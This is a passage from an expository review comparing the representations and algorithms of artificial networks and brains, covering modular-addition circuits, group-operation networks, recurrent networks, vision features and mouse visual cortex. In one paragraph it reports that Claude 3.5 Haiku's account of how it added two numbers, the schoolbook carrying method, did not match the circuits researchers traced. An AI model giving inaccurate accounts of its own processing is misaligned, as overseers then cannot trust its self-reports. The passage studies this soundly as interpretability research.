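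Brains differ from one another, so it would be odd to demand that a model resemble a monkey's brain more closely than another monkey's does. Feather and colleagues therefore propose the *NeuroAI Turing test*. Researchers choose a measure of distance and use it to compare every pair of brains, then the model with each brain. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. A model of a whole animal must also pass the same test on its behaviour.

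This is a clearer goal than a higher score, but a model could pass because there are too few data to detect a real difference. Recordings from three monkeys, for example, give only three pairs to compare. The result also depends on the measure. In Höfling and colleagues' study, the best models predicted people's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual area, but they did not reach that level under representational similarity analysis (RSA).

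Höfling and colleagues add that a model layer that resembles one visual area should also resemble the other areas as much as that area does. The similarities between areas were highly stable across people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. This test can distinguish models that ordinary scores can't, but it uses only recorded activity, so a circuit with a spare unit, like those above, could pass. Researchers can intervene on any part of an artificial network but have no comparable access to a brain, so claims that a network and a brain share an algorithm usually rest on weaker evidence than claims about two networks.

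### Where the three views predict different results

Given an adequate measure, the three views make different predictions about what happens to agreement when researchers change one thing at a time:

| Change | Contravariance principle | Platonic Representation Hypothesis | Umwelt Representation Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Agreement rises, even between single units | Agreement rises if the models become more capable in general | Agreement rises only if the systems' constraints become more alike |
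| Different architecture | Agreement falls on easy tasks but much less on hard ones | Agreement falls at first but recovers as models grow | Agreement falls, and systems group by architecture |
| Different data or goals | Agreement falls unless the new task needs the same computations | Agreement survives if capable models learn about the same world | Agreement falls, and systems group by data and goal |

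Changing only the architecture isn't a decisive test. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) trained recurrent networks with several architectures on each of three small tasks, such as remembering the last of a series of pulses. The representations clustered by architecture on both similarity measures used, one of which was CKA. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts this clustering, but the contravariance principle also predicts it for tasks this easy.

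A better experiment would vary architecture and task difficulty together and measure how much more similar two networks are when they share an architecture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that similarity on an easy task is 0.9 between networks with the same architecture and 0.6 between networks with different ones. This gap of 0.3 should shrink as the task gets harder if the contravariance principle is right, but persist if architecture has a lasting influence, as the Umwelt hypothesis implies. The networks would have to stay the same size throughout, because the Platonic hypothesis predicts that larger models are more similar anyway.

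Training networks on different data or for different goals best separates the Platonic hypothesis from the other two. Its defenders expect a network that learns to name objects and one that learns to predict the next frame of a video to become more alike as both improve. The contravariance principle predicts this only if both tasks need the same computations, and the Umwelt hypothesis predicts it only if their constraints overlap. Researchers would therefore have to specify the shared computations or constraints before training the networks.

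## Whether small networks trained on one task find the same algorithm

With a very small network, researchers can try every possible input and follow the calculation through every weight. They usually study *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face. Eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. The number of positions on the clock is the *modulus*, and most experiments use a modulus larger than 12, such as 59 or 113. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. It usually trains on some of the possible pairs and must work out the rest.

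### The Clock and the Pizza

Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned this task and found that it used a method now called the Clock algorithm. The network places each number on a circle. With 12 positions, each step is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

The network doesn't store angles, however. It stores the two coordinates of each point, the cosine and sine of its angle, which are (−0.87, −0.50) for 7 and (−0.50, −0.87) for 8. To add the angles, it uses two trigonometric identities:

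cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the inner product of that answer's point with (0, 1). The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, opposite 3, scores −1.

The identities require multiplication, which is awkward for units that only add up weighted inputs and set negative totals to zero. A transformer can also multiply using *attention*, which calculates a weight for each part of the input from the input itself, then multiplies each part by its weight.

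In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight still learned the task, but apparently by a different method, the Pizza algorithm. It starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two points. For 7 and 8, the midpoint is (−0.68, −0.68), which lies at 225 degrees, half of 450. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, 1 and 2 have the same answer as 7 and 8, and their midpoint is directly opposite, at 45 degrees. The region closest to each line forms two opposite slices of the disc, which give the algorithm its name.

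To read off the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, so that 45 and 225 degrees both become 90. It can do this roughly with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. If the midpoint is (x, y), the new coordinates are

|x| − |y| = 0.68 − 0.68 = 0

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = 1.37 / 1.41 = 0.97

This is again a point at 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. But it is slightly closer to the centre than the Clock's point, and for other pairs the difference is much larger:

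| Numbers | Right answer | Its score in the Clock | Its score in the Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails completely on opposite numbers such as 1 and 7. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is also the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network can't distinguish the two sums.

Networks work around this by using several circles at once, which can place the numbers in different orders. A circle's *frequency* is the number of times you go round it while counting from 0 up to the modulus. With a modulus of 59, two numbers that are 29 apart are almost opposite at frequency 1 but only 6 degrees apart at frequency 2. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

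Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with attention settings between fully fixed and fully learned. They classified each network by measuring whether its score for the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers, as it does in the Pizza but not in the Clock. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to use the Pizza, and those with mostly learned attention tended to use the Clock, with a sharp switch in between. The switch came later in wider networks. They concluded that small changes in settings can lead networks trained on the same data to qualitatively different algorithms. Some networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and they left the others for later study.

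For two years, the standard counterexample to universality was a reported case of two nearly identical networks learning different algorithms for clock arithmetic. If such similar networks can differ on so simple a task, there seems little reason to expect networks to agree on harder ones.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two methods are versions of one. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets a sum be split into smaller ones. Since 12 is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, the answer on a 12-hour clock is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For 7 + 8, the remainder after division by 3 is 0, so the answer must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. The remainder after division by 4 is 3, so the answer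 must also be 3, 7 or 11. Only 3 is in both sets. Evenly spaced sets like these are called *cosets*.

A unit that responds in waves can pick out a coset. If its response rises and falls four times over the 12 numbers, it responds equally to 0, 3, 6 and 9. This is exact only if the frequency and the modulus share a factor, so it can't be exact for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues found that even when the modulus had factors, networks often learned only one frequency that divided it, along with others that didn't, and both kinds of units behaved much alike. They had at first expected networks to use exact cosets in all such cases.

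They therefore defined an *approximate coset*, a set of numbers to which a wave responds similarly but not identically. Suppose a unit's response has frequency 11. With a modulus of 66, the wave repeats exactly every 6 numbers, and its peaks fall on 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60. With a modulus of 67, it repeats every 6.09 numbers. The response is highest at 0, slightly lower at 6 and 61, and lower again at 12 and 55. In general, an approximate coset around a number c is

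{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

where d is the step that moves the wave least from its peak (6 in this example), k₁ and k₂ set how far the set extends on each side, and the numbers wrap round at the modulus.

One wave is positive for about half of all the numbers, so it rules out little by itself. The network adds up waves of several frequencies, all of which peak at the right answer. In McCracken and colleagues' simplified model, the score of a possible answer k is

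score(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b) / n)

where a and b are the numbers to add, n is the modulus, and the sum runs over the network's frequencies f. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks, for example, had circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 and a modulus of 59. With frequency 3 alone, an answer that is wrong by 20 scores 0.99, almost as much as the right answer's 1. With all three, the right answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94.

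McCracken and colleagues also worked out how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m of them at random, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

A modulus of 59 requires five frequencies for a margin of a tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1) with 90% probability. A modulus a hundred times larger requires nine, because the number grows with the logarithm of the modulus. In trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

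The one exception was networks with a single hidden layer and a fixed code for each number, which learned every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Networks with an extra layer, or that learned their own code for the numbers, learned only a handful of frequencies, and the researchers don't know why. The number of frequencies a network learns therefore depends partly on its architecture, even when the task is the same.

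### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues call their theorem-like method an *abstract algorithm*, a template that leaves some steps open. They compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. Under this definition, the Clock and the Pizza could still be different ways to carry out one step of the template. That would make the result less surprising, since whether networks share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

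In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They grouped the units in each network by frequency and examined each unit's summed input before the ReLU. If attention had added the angles, all pairs with the same answer would land on the same point of a circle. In a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the pairs were instead spread over a disc, as in the Pizza. Among hundreds of newly trained networks, those with learned attention were almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention.

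An abstract from the same group, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, makes a more moderate claim. It reports Pizza-like units in the first layer of both architectures and Clock-like combinations of the two numbers in later layers. On either account, the original contrast between a Clock network and a Pizza network looks mistaken, at least for the first layer.

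But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a real difference. In the networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the totals formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They count the torus and the disc as one family because a linear map can flatten the torus into the disc, but the flattening loses information. On a 12-hour clock, the disc puts the pair 1 and 7 at the same point as the pair 2 and 8, while the torus keeps the pairs apart. The two arrangements therefore have different weaknesses, which was Marr's reason for treating two methods of stereo vision as different algorithms.

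So the networks share one algorithm if we describe it as combining several approximate cosets, but use at least two if the description includes how they find each coset. Sun and Toneva's test for equivalent interpretations requires researchers to choose the level of detail in advance. The coarser description still rules out the method most people would use for 7 + 8 on a clock, which is to add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is too large. That method also solves the task perfectly, so the task alone doesn't force a network to use cosets. But the experiments show that ordinary networks reliably learn to use them when trained by gradient descent on numbers presented as arbitrary symbols.

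### Shuffles and other groups

The numbers in modular addition form a *group*, a set whose members can be combined in pairs to give another member, where every combination can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group. Doing one shuffle and then another is the same as doing some third shuffle, which the network has to output. The order of the two shuffles matters, unlike the order of two numbers being added.

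Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks by a generalised version of the Clock. Mathematicians can write each member of a group as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined member. For a clock, the matrices are rotations. The proposed algorithm looks up the matrices of the two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. For an answer c, the score is

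score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where ρ(a) is the matrix of a, c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the entries on the matrix's diagonal. If c is right, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which gives the highest possible score.

A group usually has several basic sets of matrices of this kind, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any combination of them that identifies the answer. The group of shuffles of five cards has six, not counting a trivial one. The smallest shows only whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the others use matrices with four to six rows.

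Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the five-card task, varying only the random starting weights. Most learned the odd-or-even set and one of the two four-row sets. The others learned different sets or more sets, and none of the 50 learned the six-row set. Across seven groups and two architectures, they found signs of the same general algorithm every time. They describe these results as evidence for *weak universality*, in which networks draw on one family of solutions, and against *strong universality*, in which all networks would learn the same members of that family.

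In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up but found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the odd-or-even case. Almost every unit instead responded to a coset, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

In their account, one unit helps check whether the card that starts in place 1 ends in place 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves this card to place j, and the second moves whatever card is in place k to place 5. The card ends in place 5 exactly when j = k. The unit adds a value for j to a value for k. The values for j = 1 to 5 are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and those for k are the same with the signs reversed. If j and k are both 2, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If j is 2 and k is 4, the total is 2 + 2 = 4 and the unit becomes active, so the card can't be in place 5. If j is 4 and k is 2, the total is −4,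 which the ReLU turns into 0. The unit then stays inactive even though j and k differ, but another unit with all the signs reversed becomes active. Checking all 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place identifies the combined shuffle.

If this account is right, a network should, oddly, do better when its units output the absolute value of the total, because the ReLU discards useful information in negative totals. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks without retraining them, and the average loss, on the usual measure, fell from about two millionths to less than one trillionth. When they reversed the signs for only one of the two shuffles, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to zero. Reversing both made no difference, also as predicted.

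These results don't establish the whole account. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network they knew couldn't work as the coset account describes, and got results in the same direction. They argue that both earlier teams described individual units correctly but didn't fully explain how the units work together. In their account, the matrices permute a small set of points, such as the corners of a tetrahedron, and each unit compares two of those points. Such a unit responds both to cosets and to a single set of matrices.

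Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations more strictly. If we understand a network, we should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input, so they wrote programs that used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. For 100 networks trained on the five-card task, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For roughly half of the networks, its guarantee was also zero. Many of these networks departed from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the required pairs of points.

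Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a low guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the method of proof may have been too pessimistic. Still, the best explanation covers only about half the cases, even though the networks have one hidden layer and the task is fully known. There is strong evidence that networks find algorithms from the same family, but much weaker evidence that their complete circuits match.

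Wu and colleagues do explain one of the patterns that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, which is that networks learn one of the two four-row sets of matrices much more often than the other, although the sets are the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 ReLU units for the common set and at least 100 for the rare one. Networks therefore seem more likely to learn circuits that need fewer units, so the outcome seems to depend on the networks as well as the task. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also looks for the explanation in training, by analysing how a two-layer network learns from the complete table of answers.

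McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn approximate cosets. Clocks with a prime number of positions have the least structure of any group and shuffles have the most, so finding approximate cosets in both cases is encouraging. The researchers haven't tested the groups in between.

### Harder tasks in recurrent networks

All these experiments hold task difficulty roughly constant, so they can't test the contravariance principle, which predicts more agreement on harder tasks. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied the difficulty in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, where *solution degeneracy* means how much networks differ internally when they do a task equally well. Yamins and Nayebi also cite these experiments when discussing weights and activity.

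The recurrent networks learned four tasks:

- remember the last signal on each of several channels (the flip-flop task)
- say which of two pulses was stronger, after a delay
- produce a wave of a requested frequency
- keep track of a position from a series of movements

For each version of a task, Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks of 128 units from different random starting weights, and stopped when all had reached about the same error.

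The researchers made the tasks harder in different ways rather than along a single scale. In the first three tasks, the network had to handle more channels at once, for example by remembering 32 signals instead of 3. In the position task, they moved from two dimensions to three. In the pulse task, they also tried a longer delay and an extra question about how large the difference was.

They compared two networks' dynamics by fitting each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state from its recent states, then measuring how much the two rules differed after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. They compared weights by reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and measuring the remaining difference. They also tested the networks' behaviour on trials longer than any in training, doubling the length of either the delay or the whole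 trial.

Networks trained on harder versions had more similar dynamics in all four tasks, and their errors on the longer trials varied less, but their weights differed more. Their dynamics were still not identical. Samples of activity from two separate networks differed about ten times as much as two samples from the same network.

The result for dynamics is good support for the contravariance principle. This definition of difficulty suits the principle well, because a network that can remember 32 signals can also remember 3. The result for weights is harder to interpret, because the measure isn't corrected for the overall size of the weights. Networks trained on harder tasks moved further from their starting weights, so some of the increase may only reflect larger weights.

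Huang and colleagues increased a setting that controls how strongly training reshapes a network's internal features, without changing the task. Dynamics again became more similar and weights more different. Harder tasks also caused more reshaping, so difficulty may have these effects partly by changing how networks learn, and not only by ruling out solutions. With this setting held fixed, larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights. Yamins and Nayebi's guarantee becomes weaker in larger networks if the task stays the same, so it doesn't explain this result, although it is consistent with it.

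The result also depended on the measure of similarity. When the researchers compared static patterns of activity and ignored how one state leads to the next, harder tasks didn't consistently make networks more alike. They consider dynamics the better measure for recurrent networks, because such networks compute through changes over time. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence supports contravariance only at the level of dynamics.

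### Ordinary addition in a language model

Large language models also learn to add, though nobody trains them only for that. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into features, and followed which features influenced which others as it computed the answer.

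The model computes the sum along two parallel paths. One estimates the answer from the approximate sizes of the inputs. The other works out the last digit, using features that act like entries in a memorised table. One such feature, for example, handles adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and leads to an answer that ends in 5. The model then combines the two results. If the first path puts the answer between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95.

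Schoolchildren learn to add from right to left instead, and the 1 they carry from 6 + 9 makes the answer 95 rather than 85. The model has no separate carrying step. It uses its rough estimate of the sum to choose between those answers, so the estimate has to be accurate to within a range of about ten. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but estimating the sum of two 20-digit numbers to within ten is nearly as hard as adding them. Both methods work for two-digit numbers, so a test of accuracy on such sums couldn't show which one was used.

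The model's method is closer to the one in the small networks. The last digit of the sum is its remainder after division by 10, so it picks out a coset, and a second, independent clue selects one member. Unlike in the small networks, the second clue is the sum's rough size, which is meaningful because ordinary sums don't wrap round as sums on a clock do.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. We should probably expect this, because the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had to develop its own way of producing the answer during training. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence about its algorithm. If the researchers had not traced the features, we might have concluded that the model adds the way a schoolchild does.

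## Whether vision networks and visual cortex compute the same things

Vision is harder to study than clock arithmetic, where researchers know the right answers and can read every weight in the network. Nobody can write down the rule that turns pixels into "dog" or measure every connection in a living brain. But researchers do have hundreds of trained networks, many recordings from animals and people, and a few features simple enough to describe precisely. The clearest of these features come from the early stages of vision.

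### Edges, curves and changes of texture

Edge filters are the oldest match between networks and visual cortex, but they are weak evidence that a task forces both into the same computations. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, mention the usual explanation, efficient coding. Filters tuned to one angle and one level of detail describe natural images efficiently, so a system may develop them whatever it then does with the images. This fits Chowers and Weiss's finding that networks trained on random labels developed much the same first layer as networks trained on true ones.

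A few layers later, InceptionV1 has families of curve detectors in four successive layers. Each unit prefers curves at one angle, responds to a wide range of sizes and mostly ignores colour and brightness. Together, the units cover every angle. Researchers understand the mechanism well enough to have written a version by hand. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article on InceptionV1, points out that curve detectors were not very surprising, because neuroscientists had already found them in animals and it is easy to see how a network could build them from edge detectors and why they would be useful.

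An unexpected feature is better evidence, because two systems are less likely to share it by chance. The article describes one such feature, found in fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1. These units respond when one side of their region contains fine detail (high frequency) and the other contains only smooth, gradual changes (low frequency). Photographs that excite them often show a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the units also respond to watermark text, so they detect the change in frequency rather than objects. Each unit prefers a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen cover the full circle.

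The article also traces the circuit. Earlier layers contain one group of units that responds to fine texture at almost any angle, and another that responds to coarse texture. A detector for "fine on the left, coarse on the right" has positive weights from the fine-texture group on the left and negative weights from it on the right. Its weights from the coarse-texture group are the opposite. All the detectors combine these two groups, but in different spatial arrangements. In the next layer, they mainly help find object boundaries. Of the 20 units in that layer most strongly connected to them, eight take part in boundary detection.

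Similar detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In the other networks whose weights the researchers examined, the detectors were built the same way, from a fine and a coarse component. This comes close to Olah and colleagues' standard for universality, that the same features are connected by the same pattern of weights. But these are all convolutional networks trained on photographs, and cameras often blur the background, so the feature might be specific to photography.

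### Two-part receptive fields in mice

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found cells in mouse V1 that resemble the high-low frequency detectors in vision networks, even though mice don't learn to see from photographs. They wanted to know which changes to an image a cell ignores, without guessing the answer beforehand, and weren't looking for this feature in particular.

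Their method took two days for each group of cells. On the first day, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each, while a microscope recorded thousands of cells using a protein that glows when a cell is active. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each cell's response to any image. On photographs kept out of training, the networks' predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses after correction for noise, across 33,714 cells in 14 mice.

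The researchers then used this model to find the image that should excite each cell most. Next, they generated 20 images for each cell that were as different from one another as possible but should each still produce at least 85% of the maximum response. The cell is insensitive to whatever varies among these images. On the second day, they showed the images to the same cells in the living animal.

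In 500 cells from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the model's prediction. As a control, the researchers altered the best image in random ways, keeping the changes smaller than those in the varied images. These controls produced only 55% as much activity as the varied images, so the cells were less sensitive to the changes the model had identified than to random ones.

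For many cells, the varied images had two parts. In one part of the cell's receptive field (the region of the image that affects it), the pattern stayed fixed. In the other, the pattern could be any piece cut from one larger sheet of texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images with a fixed patch on one side and a random piece of texture on the other. These images produced 86% as much activity as the original varied images, compared with only 31% for images that filled the whole receptive field with a random piece of texture.

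About three-quarters of the cells preferred finer detail in the shiftable part than in the fixed part. To test whether this might help a mouse find the edges of objects, the researchers took photographs of birds, replaced bird and background with different striped patterns, and ran pieces of these pictures through the model. Of 1,200 cells, 99% preferred a piece that contained a boundary. At the preferred boundary, only the width of the stripes changed for 39% of the cells, only their angle for 22%, and both for 38%. Most simulated cells of the two classic types from Hubel and Wiesel's work preferred a single uniform pattern.

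Ding and colleagues write that their mouse cells "closely" parallel the artificial detectors. Both prefer fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and both probably help to find boundaries. But a mouse cell requires an exact pattern on its fixed side, whereas the artificial detectors receive input from groups that respond to coarse or fine texture in general. The mouse cells also lie on a continuum rather than forming a distinct family, ranging from cells that accept almost no shift in the pattern to cells that accept shifts across their whole receptive field.

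The match is weakest at the level of the circuit. Ding and colleagues also used a wiring map of part of one mouse's visual cortex, and found that cells tended to tolerate more variation than the cells that sent signals to them. This suggests that complex cells build on simpler ones, as in an artificial network. But the analysis covered only 19 sending cells, and it didn't identify separate groups for fine and coarse texture. The features are similar, but we don't know whether the mouse computes them in the same way as the network.

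The predictive model is itself a convolutional network, so it might make cells look more like network units than they are. The tests in live mice largely rule this out for the two-part structure, but not for the bird experiment, which the researchers ran only on the model. Researchers could also look for high-low frequency detectors in networks trained on random labels. If the detectors appeared there, the images alone would explain them.

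### Whether single units match

The comparison between mouse cells and network units assumes that single units are worth comparing. Many researchers doubt this, because cells in higher brain areas often respond to several unrelated things. If only the overall geometry of the activity matters, an individual cell's preferences could be an accident of how the brain mixes its signals.

To test whether a system's individual units are arbitrary, researchers match the units of two systems as well as they can, then rotate one system's activity at random and match them again. Rotation preserves the geometry of the activity but gives every unit a new mixture of preferences. If the match is no worse after rotation, the original units were arbitrary.

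The test requires a way to match systems of different sizes. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) treat it as a transport problem. Each unit in the first system has an equal share of goods to send, each unit in the second needs an equal share, and sending goods between two units earns the correlation between their activity. The score is the highest total that the system can earn:

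s(X, Y) = max Σ Pᵢⱼ · correlation(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i in X sends to unit j in Y. Suppose X has three uncorrelated units, and Y has copies of those three plus three unrelated ones. If we simply matched each unit in X to its best partner in Y, the score would be a perfect 1. Under soft matching, each unit in X must send half its goods to an unrelated unit, so the score is 0.5. This prevents a very large network from seeming to match everything.

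Khosla and Williams found that single units match better than chance even in deep layers, in both artificial and biological networks. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended this result in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, finding that the preferences of single units were consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. As *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) summarises the finding, vision and hearing systems align reliably better than randomly rotated versions of the same systems do.

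As Yamins and Nayebi note, their theorems lead us to expect this kind of agreement. But the theorems concern exact matches, and doing better than a random rotation is a much weaker result. The agreement could also have other causes. Khosla and colleagues found that the units' own axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring than rotated ones, so a brain might use them to save energy. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* investigates whether these axes help a network because of its nonlinear steps. The biological importance of categories such as food and faces can't be the whole explanation, because artificial networks have no biological needs and still develop units that respond selectively to such categories.

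Sometimes a property of single cells in a brain appears only in combinations of units in a network. Many cells in macaque V1 and V4 have one feature that excites them and a different one that suppresses them, and they respond in a graded way to images in between. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* compares these cells with DINO, a network trained without labels. DINO has similar axes with opposite meanings at the two ends, but they belong to the population as a whole rather than to individual units.

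### A few dimensions that most networks share

High-low frequency detectors are one feature that someone happened to notice. To find out how much of a network is shared, Chen and Bonner examined more than 200,000 dimensions of activity from four sets of vision networks. These dimensions are *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions in a layer's activity, ordered by how much the activity varies along them.

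They gave each dimension two scores. To calculate *universality*, they used a regression to predict the dimension from the activity of each other network in the set, and took the median of the correlations between predicted and actual values:

universality(d) = median(r₁, r₂, …, rₘ)

where rᵢ is the correlation for network i. For *brain similarity*, they predicted the same dimension from brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs, and averaged the correlations. Both scores are near 0 for a dimension found nowhere else and near 1 for one found everywhere.

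In every set of trained networks, most dimensions scored near zero on both. This was true even of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. But a small number of dimensions scored high on both, and dimensions that more networks shared were generally more similar to the brain. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores:

| Set of networks | Dimensions | Correlation | Correlation with component order held fixed |
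|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with different random starts | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 with different training goals | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last column matters because the first few principal components carry the most variation, which tends to make them easier to predict from anything. Allowing for this roughly halves the correlations.

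The shared dimensions of trained networks were much more brain-like than those of untrained networks, even though the untrained networks have the highest correlation. The correlation shows only that more widely shared dimensions are more brain-like than others, not how brain-like they are. In trained networks, brain similarity rose steeply among the most universal dimensions. The shared dimensions of trained and untrained networks also captured different things. In the next-to-last layer of the networks with different training goals, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, animals, food and sports. Their geometry had a correlation of 0.37 with that of written captions, compared with 0.05 for untrained networks and zero for the least universal dimensions of the trained ones.

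Chen and Bonner then kept only the ten most universal dimensions of each network, or only five, and repeated a standard comparison with visual cortex by representational similarity analysis (RSA). The scores of trained networks didn't fall, and on average rose slightly, so fewer than ten dimensions can account for a network's whole RSA score. This is partly because RSA gives most weight to directions in which activity varies a lot, and the universal dimensions tend to be among these. The result is a reason to distrust high RSA scores as evidence of detailed agreement, but it doesn't imply that visual cortex uses only ten dimensions.

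Each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons, so some dimensions with low brain similarity may have counterparts that the scanner can't detect. Chen and Bonner found the same overall trends after adjusting for how consistent the scans were between people, but this adjustment can't recover detail that the scans never contained. Still, *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) describes the same imbalance in earlier work, where networks predicted neurons much better than neurons predicted networks. The usual encoding model tests only how well a network predicts the brain, so it can give a high score to a network that is mostly unlike the brain.

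Chen and Bonner found few dimensions that were similar to the brain but limited to certain architectures or training goals. This is the study's best evidence that architecture and training goal matter little for the resemblance. It is weaker evidence that the world forces these dimensions on any visual system, because the networks with different training goals still learned from the same kind of photographs. In a preliminary test, Chen and Bonner compared networks trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces and places, and again found that the networks shared some dimensions and that these were the most brain-like. They also point out that universality is relative to the networks being compared. For example, a count of red pixels would be universal among networks trained only to produce it, but it would not interest neuroscientists.

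### What the shared dimensions represent

In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) studied more varied networks and looked more closely at what those networks share. They ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through 162 vision models and recorded each model's next-to-last layer. They then reduced each model's table of similarities between photographs to 50 dimensions, for a total of 8,100. Each dimension is a list of non-negative numbers giving the strength of some property in each photograph.

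To score a dimension, they paired the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with those of another and measured how nearly proportional the two lists of numbers in each pair were. They averaged the result over all the other models and also subtracted the agreement expected by chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. When they analysed the same model repeatedly, the median agreement was 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension fell well short of the practical maximum.

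People then labelled 1,059 of the dimensions after looking at the photographs that scored highest on each. They found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. They judged 80% of the most universal dimensions to be about the kind of object, alone or together with its appearance. Consistent with these labels, about 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions was between kinds of object, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind.

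Not every concept fits the pattern. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) used brain scans of five people to test which distinctions brains and networks preserve in the same way. The distinction between living and non-living things matched best by a clear margin, with a mismatch of 0.39 relative to shuffled data. The mismatch was about 0.73 for what a thing is made of and for whether a person can hold or ride it, worse than for some simple visual properties. The Umwelt hypothesis would lead us to expect these differences, because people handle things and image classifiers don't.

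Mahner and colleagues looked for the cause of universality by averaging each model's scores and comparing models that differed in one respect. The averages were almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.04) and with the number of weights (0.08). Among 64 models trained on the same photographs and categories, architecture had no significant effect. Models trained on a larger version of ImageNet were no more universal than those trained on the standard version.

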